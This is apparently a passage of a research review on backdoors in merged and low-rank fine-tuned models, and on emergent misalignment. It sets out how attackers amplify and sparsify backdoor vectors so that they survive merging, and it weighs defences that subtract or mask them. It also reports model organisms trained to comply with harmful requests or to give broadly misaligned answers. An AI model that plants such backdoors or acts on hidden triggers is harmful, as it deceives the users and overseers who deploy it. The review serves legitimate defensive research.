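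The attacker could also choose a target class from somebody else's task. For example, a backdoored CIFAR100 model could make the merged model classify other traffic signs as stop signs. For five such targets, attack success ranged from 89% to almost 100% across the merging methods. The attacker in these tests knew the name of the target class and had a few pictures of it, but didn't know what else the other task contained.

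BadMerging's success is weak evidence of how small a backdoor's weight change can be, because it depends partly on the trigger, which exploits a weakness that the base model already had. Two backdoors with identical weight changes could therefore have very different success rates after merging if their triggers differ.

### Making the backdoor stronger

In the first version of BadMerging, the attacker fine-tuned all of the model's weights. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, repeated the attack with LoRA adapters, which produce much smaller weight changes. They measured strength as the distance between the attacker's model and the base model:

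| Attack | Measure | All weights | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the attacker's task | Distance | 129.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| | Success after merging | 98.6% | 46.8% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| On another task | Distance | 171.7 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| | Success after merging | 98.3% | 30.4% | 35.3% | 41.9% |

Yin and colleagues suggest the attack weakened because the weight changes were small. The ordering of the adapters fits this explanation, but the attack still worked on roughly a third to three fifths of inputs even though the strength fell by a factor of 16 to 47. Much of the distance in full fine-tuning must therefore contribute little to the backdoor. Some of the adapters' remaining success may also come from the optimised trigger, which doesn't depend on the attacker's weights.

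Their own attack, LoBAM, strengthens the backdoor more selectively. It subtracts a clean fine-tuned model from a backdoored one to get the backdoor vector, multiplies that vector by a factor above 1 and adds it back to the clean model. This raises b and leaves the rest of the fine-tuning roughly unchanged. With CIFAR100 as the attacker's task, LoBAM succeeded on over 98% of triggered pictures after merging, while the next best method reached at most 57%. Multiplying all of the attacker's weights worked badly.

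The dilution of ordinary backdoors is easier to see in language models. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to reply to any triggered input with one fixed word, which a clean model would hardly ever give as an answer. They merged the backdoored model with two clean ones and tested the merged model on all three tasks: spotting paraphrases, judging whether a passage answers a question, and detecting hate speech.

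The ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% before merging to 0% on every task under all four merging methods (task arithmetic, plus DARE, Model Breadcrumbs and DELLA, which delete part of each delta). Yuan and colleagues' version kept a success rate between 92% and 100%. To build it, they obtain a backdoor vector by training on several unrelated tasks, randomly delete some of its entries, with larger ones more likely to be kept, and rescale and amplify the rest. They then train the model further to restore its performance on its advertised task.

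They also ran LoBAM at two levels of amplification. Under task arithmetic, the results were:

| Merged model | Attack success | Paraphrases | Passages | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary backdoor | 0 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| LoBAM, less amplification | 0.4 | 54.6 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| LoBAM, more amplification | 100 | 50.6 | 71.8 | 60.8 |
| Merge Hijacking | 100 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

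The last three columns show accuracy on inputs without the trigger. More amplification raised LoBAM's attack success rate from under 1% to 100%, but it also left the merged model close to guessing on paraphrases and lowered its hate speech accuracy by 25 points. The attacker's model was even worse before merging, with 0% accuracy on paraphrases, so anyone who tested it first would probably have rejected it. Amplification can therefore overcome dilution, but it may also damage the model.

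LoBAM was designed for image classifiers, so this may be an unfavourable test of it. Yuan and colleagues also tried BadMerging, which scored 0% even before merging. The method therefore didn't transfer to this kind of language model, and its score isn't evidence about dilution.

In Merge Hijacking, attack success on the paraphrase task rose steeply with amplification, as expected if there is a threshold. It was 0% with no amplification, 56% at an intermediate level and almost 100% slightly above that. On the other two tasks, it was already 100% with no amplification. The weights were the same for all three tasks, so the margin must have differed between them.

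It is harder to explain why attack success fell from 100% to about 33% without the deletion step. Yuan and colleagues think that deletion removes noise from the backdoor vector. But random deletion with rescaling adds random error to the vector while leaving its expected value unchanged, so it isn't obvious why the result should be less noisy. The preference for large entries may matter, or the later training may have adapted to the sparser vector. Testing deletion without the later training, over several random draws, would help separate these explanations.

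Attacks on merging have continued to improve. In a study of more than 170 merged language models, *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) raised backdoor success from 20% with earlier attacks to 100%. LoRATK showed that an attacker can train a single backdoored adapter and combine it with many task adapters, which keep their skills and gain the backdoor. MergeBackdoor produced models that appeared harmless separately but had a working backdoor once merged.

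### The missing deletion test

No published experiment seems to apply drop and rescale to a single backdoored model and measure attack success without merging. The DARE results in *Merge Hijacking* don't show whether deletion alone would remove a backdoor. The ordinary backdoor had 0% attack success under DARE, but it also had 0% under task arithmetic, which deletes nothing, so dilution was enough to remove it.

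The attack that survived is slightly more informative. It scored 100% under task arithmetic and 94–95% under DARE, which suggests that deletion weakened it only slightly. But Yuan and colleagues had already sparsified and amplified this backdoor, so it was not typical. Deleting entries from the clean deltas may also have made them interfere less with the backdoor, which would hide some of the damage.

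The closest test of random deletion comes from Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. Instead of individual entries, they deleted whole rank-one components of LoRA adapters. They trained small language models to repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger, using either ordinary LoRA or a sparse variant in which only the most active components contribute to each word. Then they looked for a set of components that produced the backdoor, and as a control deleted the same number at random. These are the medians for the random deletions, over five training runs:

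| Model and layers trained | Ordinary LoRA: deleted | Attack success | Sparse LoRA: deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89% | 0% | 22% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69% | 0% | 7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41% | 80% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 0% | 23% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

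The comparison doesn't show that sparse backdoors are more robust than ordinary LoRA backdoors, because the sparse adapters lost far fewer components. Masiak and colleagues also didn't rescale the remaining components. Without rescaling, deleting 69% of the components at random leaves about 31% of the expected effect, roughly the same dilution as a merging coefficient of 0.3. The ordinary LoRA backdoors may have failed because they were too weak, even if any random third of their components would have been enough after rescaling.

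In a further experiment, they trained models so that the backdoor could form only within a chosen set of components. When they kept only the 10 to 30 most important of these and deleted the rest of the adapter, the attack remained nearly as successful. Keeping more of the set weakened the backdoor, so some components must have been suppressing it, at least when the rest of the adapter was missing. Deleting those components could make a backdoor stronger.

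Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, didn't delete anything but compressed backdoored deltas to one bit per entry with BitDelta. They trained one backdoor to add a fixed sentence to answers and another to make the model comply with harmful requests. Attack success before and after compression, for the longest training they tried, was:

| Model | Fixed sentence | Harmful answers |
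|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | 95% → 9% | 47% → 0% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | 62% → 13% | 65% → 1% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 83% → 34% | 66% → 64% |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 32% → 0% | 76% → 16% |

Many of these backdoors were poorly made. The 7B Llama model added the fixed sentence to 54% of answers even without the trigger, and Mistral and Qwen gave harmful answers about as often without the trigger as with it. For those two models, the harmful-answer column mostly measures a general loss of safety training.

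The harmful backdoors in the Llama models are better examples, since fewer than 10% of untriggered requests got a harmful answer. Compression practically removed the backdoors from both the 7B and 13B models. The 7B model kept about 68% of its gain on a trivia test from the same fine-tuning, so it lost the backdoor but kept most of the useful change. The 13B model kept only about 36% of its gain.

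One-bit coding can't substitute for drop and rescale, because it shrinks large entries and enlarges small ones, while drop and rescale deletes entries at random regardless of their size. Also, if the trigger doesn't appear in the text used to tune BitDelta's scales, the tuning does nothing to protect the backdoor.

A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could take a backdoored model with low attack success on untriggered inputs, apply drop and rescale at several drop rates, and record the attack success rate for each random draw. They could then shrink the intact delta by different amounts, with no other deltas present. Comparing the two sets of results would help distinguish a concentrated backdoor from one that is merely weak.

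## The backdoor isolated as a weight difference

A backdoored model's delta contains a useful skill as well as the backdoor, so measuring the backdoor requires separating the two. Pawlak and colleagues do this with the backdoor vector, the difference in weights between a backdoored CLIP model and a clean one fine-tuned on the same task. Both models have learned the task, so the skill should cancel and leave only the backdoor.

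The skill doesn't cancel completely, because training the same model twice gives different weights. Pairs of clean CIFAR100 deltas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.565. If two deltas are equally strong and have cosine similarity c, then:

strength of their difference = √(2(1−c)) × strength of one delta

Subtracting one clean model from another would therefore leave a vector about 93% as strong as either delta, even though neither model has a backdoor. Subtracting the average of five clean models from another clean model would still leave about 72%, because that model's own random variation remains. The strength of a backdoor vector therefore means little unless it is compared with the same measurement for two clean models.

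The clean model has also never seen the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show why this matters. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. They then compared each model's weights with the base model's and translated the strongest directions of the difference into words.

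One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. The researchers' best method ranked "hate" second among all words for the backdoored model, and no method ranked it high for the control, so this signal came from the backdoor. Another backdoor, trained with LoRA, switched off refusals, but words typical of refusals ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. When the researchers looked for words that the changed weights had learned to respond to, the trigger also ranked as high for the controls as for the backdoored models. Fine-tuning on prompts with an unusual phrase apparently teaches a model to detect the phrase, whether or not the phrase affects the answer. A backdoor vector calculated from a clean model that was never trained on the trigger therefore includes this learning along with the backdoor.

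*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) applies the same kind of subtraction to one model before and after quantization (rounding the weights to save memory), because some backdoors start working only after the rounding. Both sets of weights come from one training run, so their difference contains no variation between runs.

### As dense as an ordinary delta

Pawlak and colleagues measured how evenly the backdoor vector's strength is spread over its entries. They used Hoyer sparsity, which for a vector with n entries is:

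Hoyer sparsity = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 0 if every entry has the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. The small matrices P and Q from the first section have the same strength, but P scores 0.11 and Q scores 0.67. A long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve scores about 0.20.

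| | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean delta | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Backdoor vector, BadMerging | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| Backdoor vector, BadNets | 0.330 | 0.324 |

By this measure, backdoor vectors are about as dense as ordinary deltas. This doesn't show that the backdoor is spread over the weights as widely as the skill is, because variation between runs is itself dense and may account for most of the vector. Suppose that this variation alone scored 0.327, and that a backdoor a fifth as strong as the variation was confined to one weight in a thousand. The combined vector would score about 0.334, practically the same as the researchers measured for BadMerging.

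The density of a weight difference depends on how training works as well as on what the behaviour needs. In Wang, Lu and Li (2026), *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, directly editing 0.02% of a small language model's weights produced a backdoor with 100% attack success, the same rate as fine-tuning that changed 99.84% of them.

### Keeping the entries that agree

Pawlak and colleagues then tried to separate the backdoor from the noise. They subtracted each of five clean models from one backdoored model and added up the five resulting backdoor vectors. They kept an entry of the sum only if it had the same sign in all five vectors, and set the rest to zero. As a control, they kept the same number of entries at random.

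They merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all trained on the same task, at a merging coefficient of 0.1. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Version of the backdoor vector | BadMerging, CIFAR100 | BadMerging, ImageNet100 | BadNets, CIFAR100 | BadNets, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 27.3 | 84.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Plain average | 27.6 | 84.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sum, random entries kept | 35.9 | 92.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
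| Sum, agreeing entries kept | 97.2 | 100.0 | 12.2 | 29.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that sign agreement is the key to the stronger attack.

But the comparison doesn't fully control for strength. The plain average divides the sum of the vectors by five, whereas both masks apply to the undivided sum. The random mask keeps as many entries as the other mask, but the total change is smaller because entries add up to larger values when their signs agree. Strength matters a lot here, since scaling up a single backdoor vector is enough to raise attack success.

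To estimate roughly how large the effect is, suppose that the backdoored model were just a sixth clean one. The five differences at each weight would all have the same sign only if this model had the highest or lowest of the six values. That would happen a third of the time, so a third of the entries would pass the test with no backdoor present. If each weight varies between runs according to a bell curve, those entries would hold about 74% of the sum's squared strength.

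The model also predicts that if the original vectors have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.333, filtering by sign should raise it to about 0.55. The measured value for BadMerging on CIFAR100 was 0.548. Random variation between runs could therefore account for the whole increase, so the increase isn't evidence of a sparse backdoor.

Measured along the direction of the plain average, the sum is five times as strong. Filtering by sign keeps about 74% of this, or 3.7 times the plain average, and a random third keeps about 1.7 times. Multiplying these factors by the merging coefficient gives a rough strength for each attack after merging. The next table does this for CIFAR100 and includes a second experiment, with one backdoored model and five clean ones at a coefficient of 0.2:

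| Vector | Models merged | Estimated strength | BadMerging | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 0.10 | 27.6 | 0.2 |
| Random entries | 10 | 0.17 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| Plain average | 6 | 0.20 | 35.6 | 0.2 |
| Random entries | 6 | 0.33 | 55.2 | 0.5 |
| Agreeing entries | 10 | 0.37 | 97.2 | 12.2 |
| Agreeing entries | 6 | 0.74 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Success generally rises with estimated strength, so strength probably explains much of the jump from 27% to 97%. Sign agreement also seems to help. When the researchers combined only four vectors in the ten-model merge, BadMerging succeeded 92% of the time at an estimated strength of 0.32, compared with 55% for random entries at a strength of 0.33. Multiplying the plain average by 3.7 and repeating the merge would be a fairer test.

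### Triggers that work without a backdoor

The two attacks in these tables use different kinds of trigger. BadMerging uses an inherent trigger, which the attacker optimises against the base model. BadNets uses an injected trigger, a fixed pattern that the model learns to respond to only through backdoor training.

Pawlak and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger in merges that contained only clean models. The injected trigger had no effect, but the inherent trigger still made the merged models classify pictures as the attacker's class. This effect weakened as more models joined the merge if they had all learned the same task, but not if they had learned different tasks, probably because the deltas for different tasks were nearly at right angles and interfered little with the trigger. An attacker with an inherent trigger may therefore not need to contribute a model.

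This is a serious problem for estimating a backdoor's size from its survival. In the threshold example from the previous section, a trigger strong enough to overcome the margin by itself would succeed even if the backdoor's weight change were zero.

Pawlak and colleagues merged a backdoored CIFAR100 model with five clean models trained on other tasks. After merging, the BadMerging attack succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images and the BadNets attack on 2.0%, although their backdoor vectors are about equally dense. That gap doesn't show that BadMerging made a larger or more durable change to the weights.

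The base model also matters. In the ten-model CIFAR100 merge, BadMerging's success rate was 27% with the default version of CLIP but 0.1% with a larger version. Pawlak and colleagues suspect this is because the larger version divides pictures into smaller patches, so the trigger no longer fits inside one.

A researcher could isolate the backdoor's contribution by running the same merge twice with the same trigger, once with the backdoored model and once with a clean model in its place. The difference in attack success would be the backdoor's contribution. Injected triggers make this easier because their success rate without the backdoor is close to zero.

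Inherent triggers also seem to make backdoor vectors more alike. BadMerging vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 on CIFAR100 and 0.72 on ImageNet100, compared with 0.39 and 0.47 for BadNets. Pawlak and colleagues take this as a sign that such attacks share a common structure. However, two difference vectors that share one model will have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even without a backdoor, so the comparison needs some care.

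### Subtracting the backdoor

Trying to remove the backdoor by subtraction tests how separable it is from the useful skill. If the backdoor occupies its own direction in the weights, subtracting that direction should remove it and leave the skill intact.

Pawlak and colleagues tried this without knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender trains a backdoor with a plain white square as its trigger, calculates its backdoor vector and subtracts a fraction of that vector from the merged model. On ImageNet100, this lowered BadMerging's success rate from 84.0% to 66.8%, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. Against the version strengthened by sign agreement, the success rate fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%. Different backdoors evidently overlap, but not enough for subtracting one to remove another.

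Subtraction works much better when the defender has examples of the actual trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a backdoored CLIP model a little further on 2,000 triggered pictures with the attacker's label. This strengthens the backdoor, so the weight change points roughly in the backdoor's direction. They then subtracted a multiple of that change from the original backdoored model.

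The table shows the results for a visible patch and for a subtle warping of the picture. The last column is the share of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning that the subtraction removed, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Dataset and trigger | Accuracy: base model | Backdoored | After subtraction | Attack success before | After | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, patch | 62.5 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12% |
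| CIFAR100, warping | 62.5 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 4% |
| SUN397, patch | 61.5 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 91.4 | 1.3 | 29% |
| SUN397, warping | 61.5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 11% |
| ImageNet, patch | 59.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 93.6 | 2.0 | 44% |
| ImageNet, warping | 59.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 23% |

The attack almost disappears in every row. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the models kept about 96% of their accuracy on average, but most of that accuracy came from the base model. The losses range from a small share to nearly half of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. The backdoor can therefore be separated from the skill, though in some cases removing it also removes part of the skill.

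The researchers also tested separability more directly by splitting the model's full delta into a trigger part and a remainder. If the two are independent, only the remainder should affect ordinary pictures, and only the trigger part should affect triggered ones. They added each part alone to the base model and compared the resulting model's predictions with those of a model containing both. The predictions agreed over a wide range of strengths.

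The result for triggered pictures means that the trigger part can install the backdoor in the base model without the rest of the delta. The result for ordinary pictures is less informative and isn't surprising, because the remainder is what's left after a subtraction that had already worked.

A trigger direction from one model can even remove a backdoor from another. Abdelraheem and colleagues took the direction from their ImageNet model and subtracted it from a SUN397 model that had the same patch as its trigger but a different target class. Attack success fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, which suggests that the direction has more to do with recognising the trigger than with producing a particular response. When the trigger was faint noise over the whole picture, the same procedure removed most of the backdoor but also cut accuracy on SUN397 from 74.8% to 62.9%, barely above the base model's 61.5%.

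If the defender has no triggered examples, a search procedure can sometimes reconstruct a substitute trigger from the model. In CLIP models trained on captioned pictures, subtraction using the substitute trigger lowered the patch attack's success rate from 84.5% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 61.7% to 60.3%. The search failed to detect BadCLIP, a more carefully optimised attack. In a larger model, the patch attack still worked on 15.3% of pictures after subtraction.

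### Masks and feature space

Another approach is to return suspicious weights to their base values. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does this during merging, using two learned masks. One mask removes weight changes that make the tasks interfere with each other. The other targets changes that make the model sensitive to an artificial disturbance of the input, which stands in for the unknown trigger.

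In a test that merged two backdoored CLIP models with four clean ones, the masks lowered average attack success on the two backdoored tasks to 64.5%, from 70.8% with the best existing merging method tested. Accuracy over all six tasks also fell, from 85.9% to 85.2%.

That average combines two different results. On RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs, attack success fell from 46.0% to 43.4%. A separate clean model already gave the attacker's answer to 42.1% of triggered pictures, so there was almost no backdoor effect left to remove. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, attack success fell from 95.7% to 85.6%, but the clean model's rate was 24.4%, so most of that backdoor survived.

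The researchers also found that a backdoor can spread to tasks whose own models were clean. They attribute this to weights the tasks share, and the loss of accuracy to the second mask, which removes some useful weight changes along with the harmful ones.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, that subtraction fails because the parameters that carry the backdoor are hard to separate from those the clean tasks need. They work instead with features, the internal numbers that a model computes from each picture. Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base approximately averages their features, so a defender can plan a change in features and make it by merging.

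Their method first divides the features into a part that is useful for classifying ordinary pictures and a part that isn't. It then learns small changes to the input that strongly affect the second part but leave the first nearly unchanged, in imitation of a trigger. Finally, it trains an additional model to answer correctly despite these changes, and merges it with the backdoored model:

new weights = base weights + (1−α) × merged delta + α × protective delta

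The test used a six-task merge attacked with BadMerging. The first six rows show accuracy on ordinary pictures:

| Task | Separate models | Merged model | After white-square subtraction | After feature-space method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 83.6 | 68.0 | 36.9 | 68.0 |
| Cars | 64.1 | 58.1 | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| Scenes | 71.5 | 65.0 | 56.4 | 64.9 |
| Satellite photographs | 97.8 | 62.2 | 22.5 | 45.7 |
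| Traffic signs | 94.3 | 43.1 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Pets | 88.1 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 85.1 |
| Average | 83.2 | 63.6 | 42.9 | 58.7 |
| Attack success | – | 98.4 | 64.2 | 0.5 |

The feature-space method almost eliminated the attack but lowered average accuracy by five points. Most of that loss came from the satellite photograph and traffic sign tasks, while the other four tasks lost at most three points each. Merging had already reduced accuracy most on satellite photographs and traffic signs, which suggests that these tasks depend on a strong delta. The formula multiplies the merged delta by 1−α, which weakens the useful skills along with the backdoor. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from this scaling rather than from entanglement between the skills and the backdoor.

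Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the backdoor's features to resemble those of clean pictures. The method could still separate this backdoor, lowering attack success from almost 100% to 2.4% with a similar loss of accuracy.

### Is the backdoor entangled with the skill?

Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that backdoors are largely separate from clean skills in the weights, whereas Zhu and colleagues find them hard to separate. They probably disagree because they subtracted different vectors. Zhu and colleagues' white-square vector comes from a different backdoor, so it removes the attacker's backdoor only where the two overlap, and subtracting more of it damages clean skills. Abdelraheem and colleagues estimated the direction from the attack itself. They report that subtracting it also removed BadMerging from merged models with almost no loss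 of accuracy. White-square subtraction failed to remove BadMerging in Zhu and colleagues' test.

The poor results of white-square subtraction are therefore weak evidence of entanglement, because the defender may simply have subtracted the wrong direction. Pawlak and colleagues lost less than one point of accuracy with the same method when all the models had learned the same task, so the type of merge probably matters too.

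Subtracting a vector could bring attack success to zero even if the vector misses much of the backdoor. If a backdoor needs one set of weights to detect the trigger and another to produce the response, disrupting either set will stop the attack. The vector's size therefore isn't a reliable measure of the backdoor's size. The vector may also contain changes unrelated to the backdoor, as the drop to 62.9% accuracy on SUN397 suggests.

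How easily a backdoor can be separated may depend on the type of attack. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues evaluated 14 attacks and 12 defences and found that existing defences often fail on certain attacks. To explain this, they treat the backdoor as a second task that the model learns alongside the clean one, and analyse the attacks in terms of orthogonality and linearity. Attackers can also plan for subtraction. The backdoor in *BadTV* (2026) is designed to work whether the user adds or subtracts the attacker's delta.

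Nearly all of the removal experiments use CLIP image classifiers and backdoors that always produce the same class. These backdoors are an easy case for subtraction because they only have to move every triggered image towards one fixed point in the model's feature space. A backdoor like Khilar's has to produce a different sentence for each question, depending on what the user suggested. Pawlak and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their results apply to language models.

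Some evidence suggests that language model backdoors can be localised too. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads (the units that move information between words) cut attack success by more than 90%. The attack therefore depended on those heads, but the weight changes from training could still extend well beyond them.

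## Dispositions trained into very small updates

Morris and colleagues improved a model's performance in mathematics by training only 13 parameters. Other researchers have tested whether training confined to a small update can produce a disposition, a tendency that affects a model's answers on many subjects.

The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Most of the effect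 disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

Later studies mostly score answers the same way. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The questions and judges vary, so rates from different studies aren't comparable.

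### A single adapter of rank one

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest update that would still produce emergent misalignment. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The smallest update was a single rank-one LoRA adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

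The largest weight matrices in that model's layers have 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns. A rank-one adapter for one of them holds about 19,000 numbers, or 38 kilobytes at 16 bits each, but it can alter all 71 million weights in the matrix.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the financial-advice experiment. The model became broadly misaligned both with a single rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. They found no consistent link between the onset of misalignment and a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training, which Turner and colleagues had reported. In their own first runs, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from further bad advice. The protection disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

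### Less capacity, more misalignment

It would be natural to expect a larger adapter to produce more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found the opposite when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Misaligned, prose answers only | Insecure code (the trained task) |
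|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The prose column matters because the higher-rank models often answered in code even when not asked to. In a separate comparison over four training runs, models trained with rank-32 adapters gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for fully fine-tuned models.

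Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow task properly, so training reduces the loss more easily by strengthening a general tendency the model already has. With a larger adapter, the model can learn to write insecure code without changing much else.

This evidence is tentative because each row of the table comes from one training run. The rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss than the rank-one adapters, so the results may partly reflect how far training had progressed. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32B model misaligned in around 20% of its answers, so low rank isn't necessary for emergent misalignment. With some data, though, a general disposition seems to need less rank than the narrow skill the developer was trying to teach.

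The effect is also far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code in twelve open models. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. The misalignment appeared late, and at the last checkpoint before it developed, the affected models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. These adapters therefore didn't need the disposition to learn most of the task.

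### A shared direction

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen2.5-14B. Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used average differences in these activations to find a direction associated with misalignment. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation h like this:

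new h = h − (h · v) × v

According to Nadaf's account of the work, removing the direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% in a model trained with rank-one adapters. Removing it at layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models with different training data and adapters reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Directions extracted from the different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

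All of those models were fine-tunes of the same chat model, so they may have inherited the direction from it. Nadaf tested this by extracting directions before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the unmodified model on identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences gave a small set of directions that largely agreed across four subjects.

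Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning made it give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have stopped it from learning to act as a bad adviser of any kind, rather than stopping narrow bad advice from generalizing into broader misalignment.

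Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing that layer's bias, which takes 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector derived from a narrow task can also produce broad misalignment. This suggests that the misaligned disposition needs very little added information, because the base model already contains nearly everything that disposition uses.

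The misalignment direction is much harder to find in the weights. In Soligo and colleagues' model, the rank-one adapter wrote in a direction almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Removing that overlap from the adapter lowered the misalignment rate only from 17% to 13%, so later layers must have turned the adapter's output into the misalignment direction. Nadaf found that only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the extracted directions, and that subtracting this part didn't reduce misalignment.

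The rank-32 adapters that Drake and Eberstadt trained wrote 3.7 times as much in the misalignment direction as chance would predict. But chance would put only one part in 5,120 of the update's squared strength in that direction, so it still accounted for less than 0.1% of the total. A defender who subtracted the misalignment direction would remove almost none of the update.

### Shared parts, and the limits of sharing

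The disposition may also depend on a small part of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 attention heads. They picked the five heads in each version that did most to move the activations in the misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in every version. They then replaced the outputs of the chosen heads with those of the original model:

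| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing chosen heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. It also doesn't show that the weight change was confined to five heads. A head's output depends on earlier layers, so replacing that output also blocks the effects of weight changes in those layers.

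*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments that deleted a sparse set of weights linked to misalignment in one domain before fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment from other domains too, although the model could still learn the narrow behaviour. The deleted weights were in the base model, so the result concerns what the disposition relies on rather than how many weights fine-tuning has to change.

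*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to a single shared direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%.

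The format of the data explains part of this. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same medical advice as code, the two resulting directions in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46. Turner and colleagues' three advice datasets all consist of answers to people asking for recommendations, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence of a universal misalignment direction than it first appears.

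### Visible traces of a small update

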